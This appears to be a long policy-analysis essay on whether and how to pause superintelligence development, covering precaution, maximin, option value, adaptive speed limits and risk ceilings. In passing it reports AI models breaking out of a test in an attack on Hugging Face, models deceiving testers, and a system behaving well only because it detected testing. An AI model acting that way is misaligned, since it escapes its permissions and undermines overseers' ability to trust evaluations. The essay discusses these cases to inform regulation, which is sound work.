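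In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might reveal whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI development, disputes the contrast. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the prediction site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more.

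The group also recalls early 2020, when some commentators dismissed a Covid-19 pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. It objects to the idea that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were sure of being safe. The comparison is limited because epidemiologists had earlier pandemics and daily case counts to work from, and nobody has the equivalent for an AI takeover. The group admits that it picked a scare that came true over ones that didn't, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. But its objection doesn't depend on how often scares come true, because people who wait for proof are still relying on the danger being small.

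Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody can reliably predict the consequences of inaction. Instead of relying on expected value, they propose preferring robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection easily meet this standard. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a similar approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and think some preparation is justified despite substantial uncertainty.

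Robustness is less helpful for judging the measures that people dispute. Limits on who may build powerful AI could help contain a superintelligence, but they could also concentrate the market and create single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such limits, yet they cautiously recommend releasing models openly. They admit that open release might make a superintelligence harder to control, so by their own test it should fail too.

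Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, leaves more room for restraint. They write that restrictions based on anticipated harm are sometimes warranted but need a stronger justification, particularly when a less restrictive alternative exists. Their preferred alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Better defences for power grids and hospitals could make a takeover harder, but adapting afterwards is impossible if the harm is extinction.

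### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against serious threats before scientists agree about them. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development contains the best-known weak version. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or permanent damage should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

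The Wingspread statement of 1998 is stronger. It calls for precautions even when scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and adds that the "proponent of the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, gives the example of a company that wants to build a plant near a fragile natural area. Under the Wingspread rule, the company has to prove that the plant is safe, whereas regulators previously had to prove that it was dangerous before they could restrict it.

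Under the weak version, a government can't reject a pause just because nobody has proved the danger. The weak version doesn't specify when to pause, and it covers only "cost-effective" measures, so someone still has to estimate what a pause would achieve and what it would cost. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, goes further and argues that the human right to life gives states a duty to regulate AI, because conclusive evidence of an existential threat may arrive too late. States might still be able to meet that duty with measures well short of halting development.

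Applied to AI, the strong version would require a developer to prove a system is safe before building it. If Irving is right that tests on weaker systems can't settle how more capable ones will behave, no developer could meet a strict standard of proof, and the rule would amount to a ban. A regulator could ask for less, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The two sides would then have to agree on how safe is safe enough.

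Many versions of the principle also require some minimum of evidence before precautions apply. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out, in the debate over whether AI systems can suffer, that such a threshold gives no guidance when nobody can say with confidence which side of it a system is on. The same problem arises with AI takeover. If precautions applied above a 1% chance of extinction, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament would disagree about whether that threshold had been met.

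The philosopher Katie Steele gives the principle a more modest role in *The precautionary principle*. She treats it as guidance for setting up a decision, by comparing feasible alternatives and including scientifically uncertain outcomes. A government following her advice would have to include an AI takeover among the possible results of a launch, even without an agreed probability, but it would still need a rule for choosing among the alternatives.

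### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin, one such rule, compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A guest who must not miss a wedding might take a slow train that always runs instead of a fast one that the railway sometimes cancels. At worst, the slow train means a dull journey and the fast one means missing the wedding, so the guest doesn't need to know how often the railway cancels the fast one.

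If people applied maximin to everything, they would never cross a road. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which come from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
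3. The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasts, AI meets maximin's condition about probabilities, so their argument against restriction supports one of the premises for using this very cautious rule. But people who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range, which maximin would ignore.

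The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. It fails for anyone who accepts Bostrom's surgery analogy, because they can't be indifferent to the centuries of life that a launch might bring. People who expect AI mainly to bring wealth could be nearly indifferent, since in one of Jones's models even infinite wealth adds little to the wellbeing of an average American. The condition is also easier to meet for a short pause than for a permanent ban, because a pause only postpones the benefits.

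Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but maximin favors restraint only if restraint guarantees something better. A world without superintelligence could still end in nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If those count as realistic, the worst case is extinction whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. A supporter of restraint might reply that only catastrophes caused by the decision should count. An opponent could then say that a ban would be the cause if humanity died in a pandemic that superintelligence would have stopped.

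The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle widely agree that a threat must be realistic, because otherwise any fantasy could justify a ban. Carlsmith's six premises describe a route to takeover, and in the Hugging Face attack, models broke out of a test without permission. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that took its instructions dangerously literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone gave it major ones. But a system that deceived its testers might not fail. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem. They may be right, but a threat can be realistic even if engineers will probably deal with it.

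AI therefore only partly meets Gardiner's conditions, and the case for applying maximin is stronger for a temporary halt than for a permanent one. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single rule could capture what people mean by precaution. It instead describes several precautionary practices in navigation and denies that anyone can rank them from weak to strong. If the same is true of AI, it may make no sense to ask whether close monitoring is a weaker precaution than slower development.

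### Using a range of probabilities

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Andrew Lohn, 2026) explains how to express partial knowledge without a single probability. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star. The evidence therefore supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resembled the visible ones would give a single probability of 1/3.

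Two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may therefore mean different things. One may have firm evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, while the other may have almost no evidence either way. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as asking for a probability. But he warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when experts contradict each other.

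If someone can defend a range of probabilities, they can use a decision rule that works with ranges. The table below uses invented values. Success today is worth 100, catastrophe 0, and a world that never builds superintelligence 50. During a pause, researchers run tests that always reveal whether the system is dangerous. If it is safe, they launch it late, which is worth 90. If it is dangerous, they cancel it, which is worth 40 because they have spent money and thieves may have copied the work. The best guess is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, but any figure from 1% to 50% is defensible.

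| Option | Value if dangerous | Value if safe | Expected value at 10% | Lowest expected value in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Pause and test | 40 | 90 | 85 | 65 |
| Never build | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Maximin favours never building, since 50 is the best of the three worst cases. Expected value at the best guess favours launching now. A mixed rule that weights the last two columns equally gives 70 for launching, 75 for pausing and 50 for never building, so it favours the pause. The pause wins as long as the lowest expected value gets more than a quarter of the weight.

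With Irving's range of 10–90% and his midpoint of 50%, both expected value and the equal mix favour the pause. Someone who looked only at the lowest expected value in that range would never build.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasts vary wildly, but the table also shows that this prevents a decision by expected value only when the forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold where the better choice changes. In the table, launching beats pausing at every probability below 20%. The middle half of the experts in the 2022 tournament all fell below that level, so they would all have chosen to launch, even though their figures differed by a factor of 48. If pausing a safe system lost one point instead of ten, the threshold would drop to about 2.4% and these experts would fall on both sides of it.

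Real tests would sometimes miss the danger, so the worst outcome of a pause would still be catastrophe. Maximin would therefore rank pausing no higher than launching at once, however rarely the tests failed. The mixed rule would take the failure rate into account, but no experiment can show how much weight the lowest expected value deserves. Two governments with the same evidence could choose differently, without either making a mistake about AI, because one was more cautious.

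### One model or the whole series

Applying any of these rules requires first deciding what the options are. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle may lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether a government considers one AI system or all of them. Each slightly more capable system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle would favour building it, but the series as a whole may be dangerous enough to call for caution.

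For example, if each new model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and precautions applied above 1%, no single model would qualify, but fifty such models would carry a combined risk of about 4.9%. Judging models one at a time therefore conflicts with judging them together, so a government can't choose an option that looks best both ways. Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider one system at a time because they have been short-sighted about climate change.

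Vredenburgh also examines a suggestion by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that an accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban on powerful AI. A regulator who believed this might leave safety rules lax on purpose. In her view, the regulator would then be using the victims as a mere means to help other people. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change public opinion without ending humanity.

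Some dangers might give no such warning. Vredenburgh compares them to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually become fragile while surviving ordinary shocks, until one shock brings down the whole system. She suggests stress tests for institutions that depend on AI, like the ones central banks now run.

A government could address the problem of scope by setting a risk limit for the whole series of models and counting each model's risk against it. But it would need an estimate for every model, which deep uncertainty rules out. Irving's "phase shift" also suggests that the risk may not come in small, equal steps. If most of it comes with the first system that its supervisors can't check, a government that considered each model separately could still act in time, provided it recognised that system before anyone built it.

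### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague" and "incoherent", according to Ethics Unwrapped. It is vague because it doesn't specify how much precaution is enough, and incoherent because regulation can also do harm. If a possible catastrophe is enough reason to forbid superintelligence, the lives that superintelligence might have saved seem to be enough reason to forbid the ban. Sunstein suspects that people overlook this because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. They notice the danger from a new technology but forget the benefits they would miss without it.

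*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses a more formal version of the charge, the philosopher Martin Peterson's argument that the precautionary principle, when stated precisely, is incoherent as a decision rule.

The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle by adding a requirement of proportionality. A precaution has to pass the same test as the activity it restricts, so a version of the principle that would forbid both is unusable and needs adjusting. Among the precautions that pass, people should choose the one that works with the fewest drawbacks.

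Suppose an action fails the test if it has a credible route to catastrophe. Launching a superintelligence fails if Carlsmith's argument is credible. A pause of a few months passes unless someone can describe a credible way for it to end in catastrophe. A permanent worldwide ban is harder to judge, because enforcing it might require a dangerous concentration of power, and the ban could leave humanity without help against other threats. Steel's requirement of lowest cost also counts against a ban if a shorter halt or a trigger would give the same protection.

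This answers Sunstein's charge that precaution must forbid everything, but only for people who accept the test. If the test counted any large number of preventable deaths as unacceptable, Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day would count against even a short pause, and the principle would again forbid both pausing and proceeding. Narayanan and Kapoor could also argue that some restrictions have their own credible route to catastrophe because they create single points of failure. People can check that claim for each proposal by examining how the restriction would work.

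In an online debate, an opponent of delay took the symmetry further. The opponent argued that if nobody knows what values future AI systems will have, those values might be better than people's, and a delay would then keep worse values in charge for longer. Not knowing would be no more a reason to delay than to accelerate, and a 51% chance that delay is better would be too fragile a basis for a pause. The opponent recommended focusing on effects that people can analyse with some confidence, such as the benefits to those alive now, and concluded that acceleration was probably better.

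The argument counts against anyone who infers from ignorance alone that AI development should be delayed. It doesn't justify acceleration either, because leaving the long-term effects out of the calculation amounts to assuming that they cancel out. We are also not completely ignorant of those effects. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and there is no equally general reason to expect that their values would be better than ours.

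Critics of a pause ask how anyone would know when it was safe to end it. A commenter on *An AI Slowdown Is Better Than a Pause* replied that developers who keep building more capable systems face the same problem, since the only extra evidence they gain is whether everyone is still alive. That is an exaggeration, because researchers can also learn from studying the new systems. But a government can end a pause that proves unnecessary, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. How much that difference matters depends on what people could learn before they had to choose again.

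## Waiting in order to learn

Postponing a launch has a benefit if people might learn something in the meantime. Economists call this benefit option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. Comparing only launching with never launching leaves it out. Option value can justify restraint even for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely and launching is worth the risk.

### Postponing a good bet

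The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could develop or preserve. Nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it, but a planner who preserves it this year can still build next year. If the planner may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value. Development may therefore be worth postponing even when its expected value is positive.

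Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. It pays +1 if it is safe and −5 if it is dangerous, and leaving it unused pays 0. Going ahead now is worth

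0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

Waiting one period multiplies every payoff by 0.9, because the payoffs arrive later. If the wait reveals whether the technology is safe, the developer launches only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the wait reveals nothing, the developer faces the same bet a period later, worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

Real tests fall somewhere in between. If they detect a share s of dangers and never condemn a safe technology, waiting is worth

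0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5 × (1 − s)) = 0.36 + 0.45s.

This exceeds 0.4 once s is above about 9%, so waiting is better even if the tests miss nine out of ten dangerous technologies. The threshold is low because waiting loses only 0.04, while an undetected danger loses 5. The threshold would rise to about 34% if waiting took away 30% of the value instead of 10%, or to about 27% if the tests wrongly condemned a tenth of safe technologies.

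The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. With perfect tests, that is 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45 in this example. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes it from the option value that investment theorists use, which is the net gain from waiting instead of acting now, here 0.81 − 0.4 = 0.41. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives an equivalent rule, that investors should commit only when deferring a project costs more than the information they would gain is worth.

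*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later.

In Bostrom's waiting model, safety work made the technology less dangerous, but in this example waiting only lets people find out which kind of technology they have. This is a difficulty for Irving because, if the central disputes about AI will stay open however long developers wait, s may be close to zero, and he would have to justify a pause by the safety knowledge it produces instead. However, s can reach 9% without anyone settling those disputes. A few tests that each exposed one kind of dangerous system might be enough.

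### Information that comes with time

How long to wait depends partly on where information about the risks comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it comes with time alone. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have harmful uses whose damage exceeds its benefits. If it does, the harm is discovered at a random date that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

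Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology has such uses. In the paper's numerical example, the chance starts at 20%, and any harm takes 20 years on average to appear. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. As the chance falls, more sectors should switch, beginning with those where the harm would be smallest.

Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that a disaster would cost between one and five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back to the old one. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60 years.

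A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with its capabilities and it would do more harm to the sectors that cannot stop using it. Its benefits also keep growing for so long that a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit the claim about slower spread to cases where the damage is large.

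The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations and depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The model also concerns the use of a technology, not its development, and the disasters in it fall far short of extinction. More importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They say they assumed this mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption might in practice speed up learning or increase the risk.

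### Information that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. In his main model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If they use it at a tenth of its full scale, they have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a harm that exists.

The earlier example shows how much this changes. Suppose the technology is worth +1 or −5 in each of two periods, second-period values are multiplied by 0.9, and people can stop using it after the first period. Full use in the first period is worth 0.4 on average and reveals whether the technology is safe. People then continue only if it is, which adds 0.81, for a total of 1.21. If they hold back in the first period, they learn nothing and can expect only 0.36 from using it in the second.

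Early use can be worthwhile even if the expected value of the first period is negative. If the chance of danger is 20%, the first period has an expected value of −0.2, but what people learn from it makes the second worth 0.72. They should try the technology if the chance of danger is below about 28%. That threshold would fall to about 17% if they expected to learn nothing.

When people can't stop using the technology, a trial also commits them to any harm it reveals. At a 10% chance of danger, the best scale for the first period is about 94% of full use, only slightly less than if they could stop. At 18%, immediate full use has a negative expected value, but a trial at about 45% of full use is still worth running.

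Gans compares learning from use with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early use. An optimist here would adopt the technology even without expecting to learn anything, and a pessimist would not.

| Source of information | If people can stop using it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More early use | Less for optimists, more for pessimists |
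| Laboratory work over time | No change | Less for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many medicines and building materials do. They are less informative when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, a short trial might find that chatbots discourage students and make schoolwork harder to assess, but miss the personal teaching they could offer over a longer period. A regulator relying on that trial might delay something harmless.

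Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society would survive in the first period. After an AI takeover, nobody would be left to use what had been learned. His argument therefore supports releasing systems whose failures people could survive, but gives no reason to launch one that might kill everyone. If Irving is right about the "phase shift", even years of experience with weaker systems may reveal little about a system that dangerous.

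### Adaptive speed limits

AI developers learn both by building more capable systems and by spending more time studying the ones they have. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both in one model and ask how a regulator should control a firm that may know more than the regulator does.

In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society. At each date the firm decides how far to scale it up, and can never scale it back down. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting at the same scale. Learning some facts may require both, such as a side effect that appears only after a technology has operated on a large scale for years. New information can also change the meaning of old results, as when researchers discover that an AI system behaved well in earlier tests only because it detected that it was being tested.

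The firm knows everything the regulator knows and perhaps more, but it may gain more than society does from a good technology or suffer less from a bad one. It will therefore sometimes want to continue when society would prefer it to stop.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposed policy, an adaptive speed limit, works as follows:

1. The regulator calculates how far it would scale up the technology at that date if it were in charge, using only its own information and allowing for what it may learn later.
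2. It makes that level the cap. The firm may stay below it without paying any tax, but faces a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it.
3. At the next date the regulator repeats the calculation with whatever it has learned. Good news raises the cap, and bad news can hold it where it is.

A cap that stays at the level already reached is a pause.

Their first theorem is that this policy gives the regulator the best possible worst-case guarantee. Whatever the firm learns privately, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself. No policy can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing extra. The guarantee holds because the firm is more eager to scale up than society is, so any news bad enough to make the firm hold back would make society want to hold back too.

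In the 10% example, suppose the regulator expects to learn nothing by waiting, so it sets the cap high enough to allow a launch, which is worth 0.4 to society on average. The firm gains 1 if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the firm loses 1 and society loses 5. If the firm's private research always reveals which is true, the firm launches only when the technology is safe, and society's average gain rises to 0.9.

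Now suppose the research is less conclusive. Two times in three it shows there is no danger, and otherwise it raises the chance of danger to 30%. The firm launches in both cases, although society would prefer it not to launch when the chance is 30%. Society's average is 0.4, the same as if the firm had learned nothing.

A tax alone may give no such protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, used an earlier model in which the firm learns only by developing the technology. Under what they call weak optimism, a firm may stay just hopeful enough to continue as long as no disaster happens, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. With a tax proportional to development, the possible harm to society has no limit. A hard cap limits that harm, and it need not hold up progress forever because the regulator can raise the cap as it learns.

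Their second theorem, in the 2026 paper, shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides the guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to switch to a better one. A firm therefore can't gain by speeding up or stalling in the hope that the regulator will change its mind.

The worst-case guarantee covers what the firm might learn and how much it likes risk, but not the chance that the technology is bad. The regulator has to put a number on that chance to calculate the cap, which is a problem under deep uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo are therefore as cautious as maximin about the firm, but they still rely on expected value for the technology.

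The theorems also assume that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and enforce the cap, and that there is only one firm, so no rival can overtake it. The model doesn't cover a firm that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. The theorems also don't determine how high a cap on AI should be today. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, and who should answer it, to democratic debate.

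In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the proposed pause "premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems have since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

They wrote that in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Supporters of learning by doing could reply that the attack exposed a danger without doing more harm than society could bear. But the years without serious harm are reassuring only if people would probably have seen signs of a real danger by now. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that superintelligence would be dangerous. If weaker systems had a 50% chance of revealing such a danger, their good record lowers the figure to about 5%. If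 they had only a 5% chance, the figure stays above 9.5%.

### Restraint can be hard to reverse

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know its effects, so much depends on it that changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

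Gans points to nuclear power, where early choices followed military criteria instead of those that might have favoured safety and efficiency. He suggests paying for research into several AI designs, so that a regulator who discovers a harm has an alternative.

Collingridge recommended trial and error in small steps, with flexible designs, quick learning and limited consequences for mistakes. He advised against technologies that can't be developed this way. His advice favours paced development over a race, and it counts against superintelligence if the last step would be so large that people couldn't survive a mistake. It also counts against a long halt, because developers would have no trials to learn from.

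Early restraint avoids entrenchment, but the deaths that Bostrom counts against delay are irreversible too. A pause may also become permanent. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany began a moratorium on nuclear energy that it expected to last three months. The moratorium became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants.

Opponents of long pauses see several reasons to expect the same with AI. A government that demanded proof that a system wasn't hiding its intentions might wait for decades. People who feared for their jobs would have a reason to defend the halt regardless of the test results. Governments might also hesitate to end a halt for fear of the sudden jump in capabilities that Bostrom warns of, and the jump would grow the longer they waited.

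The 10% example can include this danger if we add some chance, unrelated to the test results, that the pause never ends and the technology yields no benefit.

| Share of dangers the tests detect | Value of waiting if the pause ends | Largest acceptable chance that it never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.585 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.81 | 51% |

With perfect tests, waiting is worthwhile even if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is nearly 50%, but with weak tests, a much smaller chance makes it not worth waiting. Weak tests would probably also make a pause more likely to last too long, since a government is most likely to keep extending it when the results are inconclusive.

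A pause that merely lasts longer than planned is easier to justify. Waiting up to seven periods would still be better than launching at once if the tests were perfect, and waiting up to four would be better if they detected half of the dangers.

Opponents of a pause argue that as training gets cheaper, more people could break the rules, and a government could stop them only with ever more surveillance, perhaps worldwide, which they see as a path to a global police state. But most governments and citizens would probably end the pause rather than accept a police state, so the harder a pause is to enforce, the less likely it is to become permanent. It could still do lasting damage before it ended, because institutions built for surveillance may outlive their original purpose.

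An adaptive speed limit can solve the problem only if the regulator raises the cap when the news is good. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a regulator who wants only what is best for society. A regulator who answers to voters afraid of losing their jobs might keep the cap low after the safety question had been settled. Later voters could overturn that decision, but the repeal would come too late for people who had died in the meantime.

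## What a delay must achieve

A delay makes superintelligence safer only if people use the time to protect later systems. Bostrom's waiting model assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but nobody has measured the real rate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan instead treats safety productivity (how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard) as unknown and works out what a regulator could still promise.

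### Four ways to slow a developer

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers the US government four options for pacing its own companies. Three of the options restrict how companies use compute, the chips and electricity that run AI.

1. In a temporary pause, companies use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Companies keep minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, for example 70% and 25%, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
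3. Companies may use AI in their own research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Each company must keep its risk below a limit, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The AI Futures Project would begin with the pause as a stopgap, move to the second or third option, and adopt the risk limit once competent assessors exist. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the second option requires companies to publish what they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of research they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant.

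A risk limit would reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer but less efficient design. But it would depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies could lobby the assessors, and a government could use their judgement to punish a company it disliked.

Gan calls the limit in the fourth option a risk ceiling. The second promise he studies is a development deadline, a limit on how late each level of capability may arrive. It comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The rival makes no choices in Gan's model and only sets the deadline.

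### How the model works

A developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability starts at the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends at an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Progress accelerates because better models speed up the research and because compute doubles every six months.

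There are two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating a model, so it builds up with every month spent at a given level. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard of the current model and all later ones.

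Slowing down leaves the total step hazard unchanged but adds months of state hazard, so a slower pace would be more dangerous if safety research achieved nothing. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. If safety research were useless, minimum compute shares that delayed the final model by a year would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring AI research to use older models would raise it by 16.8.

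An early pause is an exception. A 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything, because compute would keep growing and the developer would later pass through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that step hazard does not rise disproportionately with speed, so anyone who fears a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause has reason to doubt it.

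### The minimum learning time

Suppose the final model would have a state hazard of h a month without any safety knowledge, and the regulator promises a ceiling of c. The promise requires

h × e^(−S) ≤ c, or S ≥ ln(h/c).

If knowledge can grow by at most r a month, then after T months S is at most rT. The developer therefore needs

T ≥ ln(h/c) / r.

Pausing or reordering the research cannot shorten this time. If this time exceeds the normal development time plus the delay the deadline allows, no policy can keep both promises.

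In the scenario, the final model's unprotected hazard, h, is about 2.82, and the ceiling, c, is 0.0492. That ceiling corresponds to a chance of catastrophe of about 4.8% a month for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies. Because h is about 57 times c, S has to reach about 4.05, which is equivalent to halving the hazard about 5.8 times.

At full speed, a developer gives 5% of its compute to safety research, and each month of that research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Moving all compute to safety multiplies safety compute by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. At that rate, halving the later hazard takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

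Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12, for a total of 30. The minimum of 17.2 months fits within that total, but it would double to about 34 months if research were half as productive as Gan assumes. The promises become impossible to keep once productivity falls below 0.57 of the assumed value (17.2/30). That threshold would rise to about 0.72 if the rival needed only six months to catch up, and fall to about 0.41 if it needed two years.

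### Learning first

The 0.57 limit is too generous, since it lets the developer spend all its compute on safety for 30 months and still finish building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy. The developer spends the first 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then compute has quadrupled, so the development research that would have taken half the compute takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety.

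This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. This requirement is higher than the 0.57 limit mainly because resuming development brings back step hazard, which doubles the final model's hazard and so requires one more halving. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value, Gan's results neither provide a policy that keeps both promises nor rule one out.

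At a productivity of 0.69, learning first leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. But the 75% assumes the higher, fitted productivity, at which learning first would leave a 2% risk, so the comparison understates the benefit.

These figures are low because the policy's hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would add up to a 77% risk, slightly worse than racing. A regulator who wanted to limit the total risk would therefore have to cap the sum of the monthly hazards as well.

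Customers would receive nothing until month 30, a loss of 13% of the value of five years of service and all of the value of the first two years. The five-year loss looks small because computing power keeps growing, so most of the value comes in the later years. A company that depends on sales might not survive until then.

A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could choose a version with a smaller loss. The developer would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The loss would fall to 4.1% over five years, though it would still be about half over two years, and the remaining risk would be 8%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce the loss from restraint even if the danger remained in dispute.

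### Judgments, not estimates

These figures all follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain how fast development would go and how hard alignment would be. It supposed that the climb would take a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% risk of takeover, and that a good system of risk limits could reduce that risk to about 40%.

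Gan calculates the "fitted" productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause would produce the fall from 75% to 40%. This gives a learning rate of 8.3% a month, which is far more optimistic than the 10% a year in many of Bostrom's calculations. At 10% a year, with the other numbers unchanged, the minimum learning time would be about 14 years.

A smaller change in the original guess also matters. If the group had guessed that the risk would fall to 60%, the fitted productivity would be about 3.6% a month. With the same ceiling and the same 75% risk at full speed, the minimum delay would be more than 31 months, and neither promise could be kept even at the fitted value. A regulator therefore can't use 0.57 as a pass mark until someone has measured the productivity it is a fraction of.

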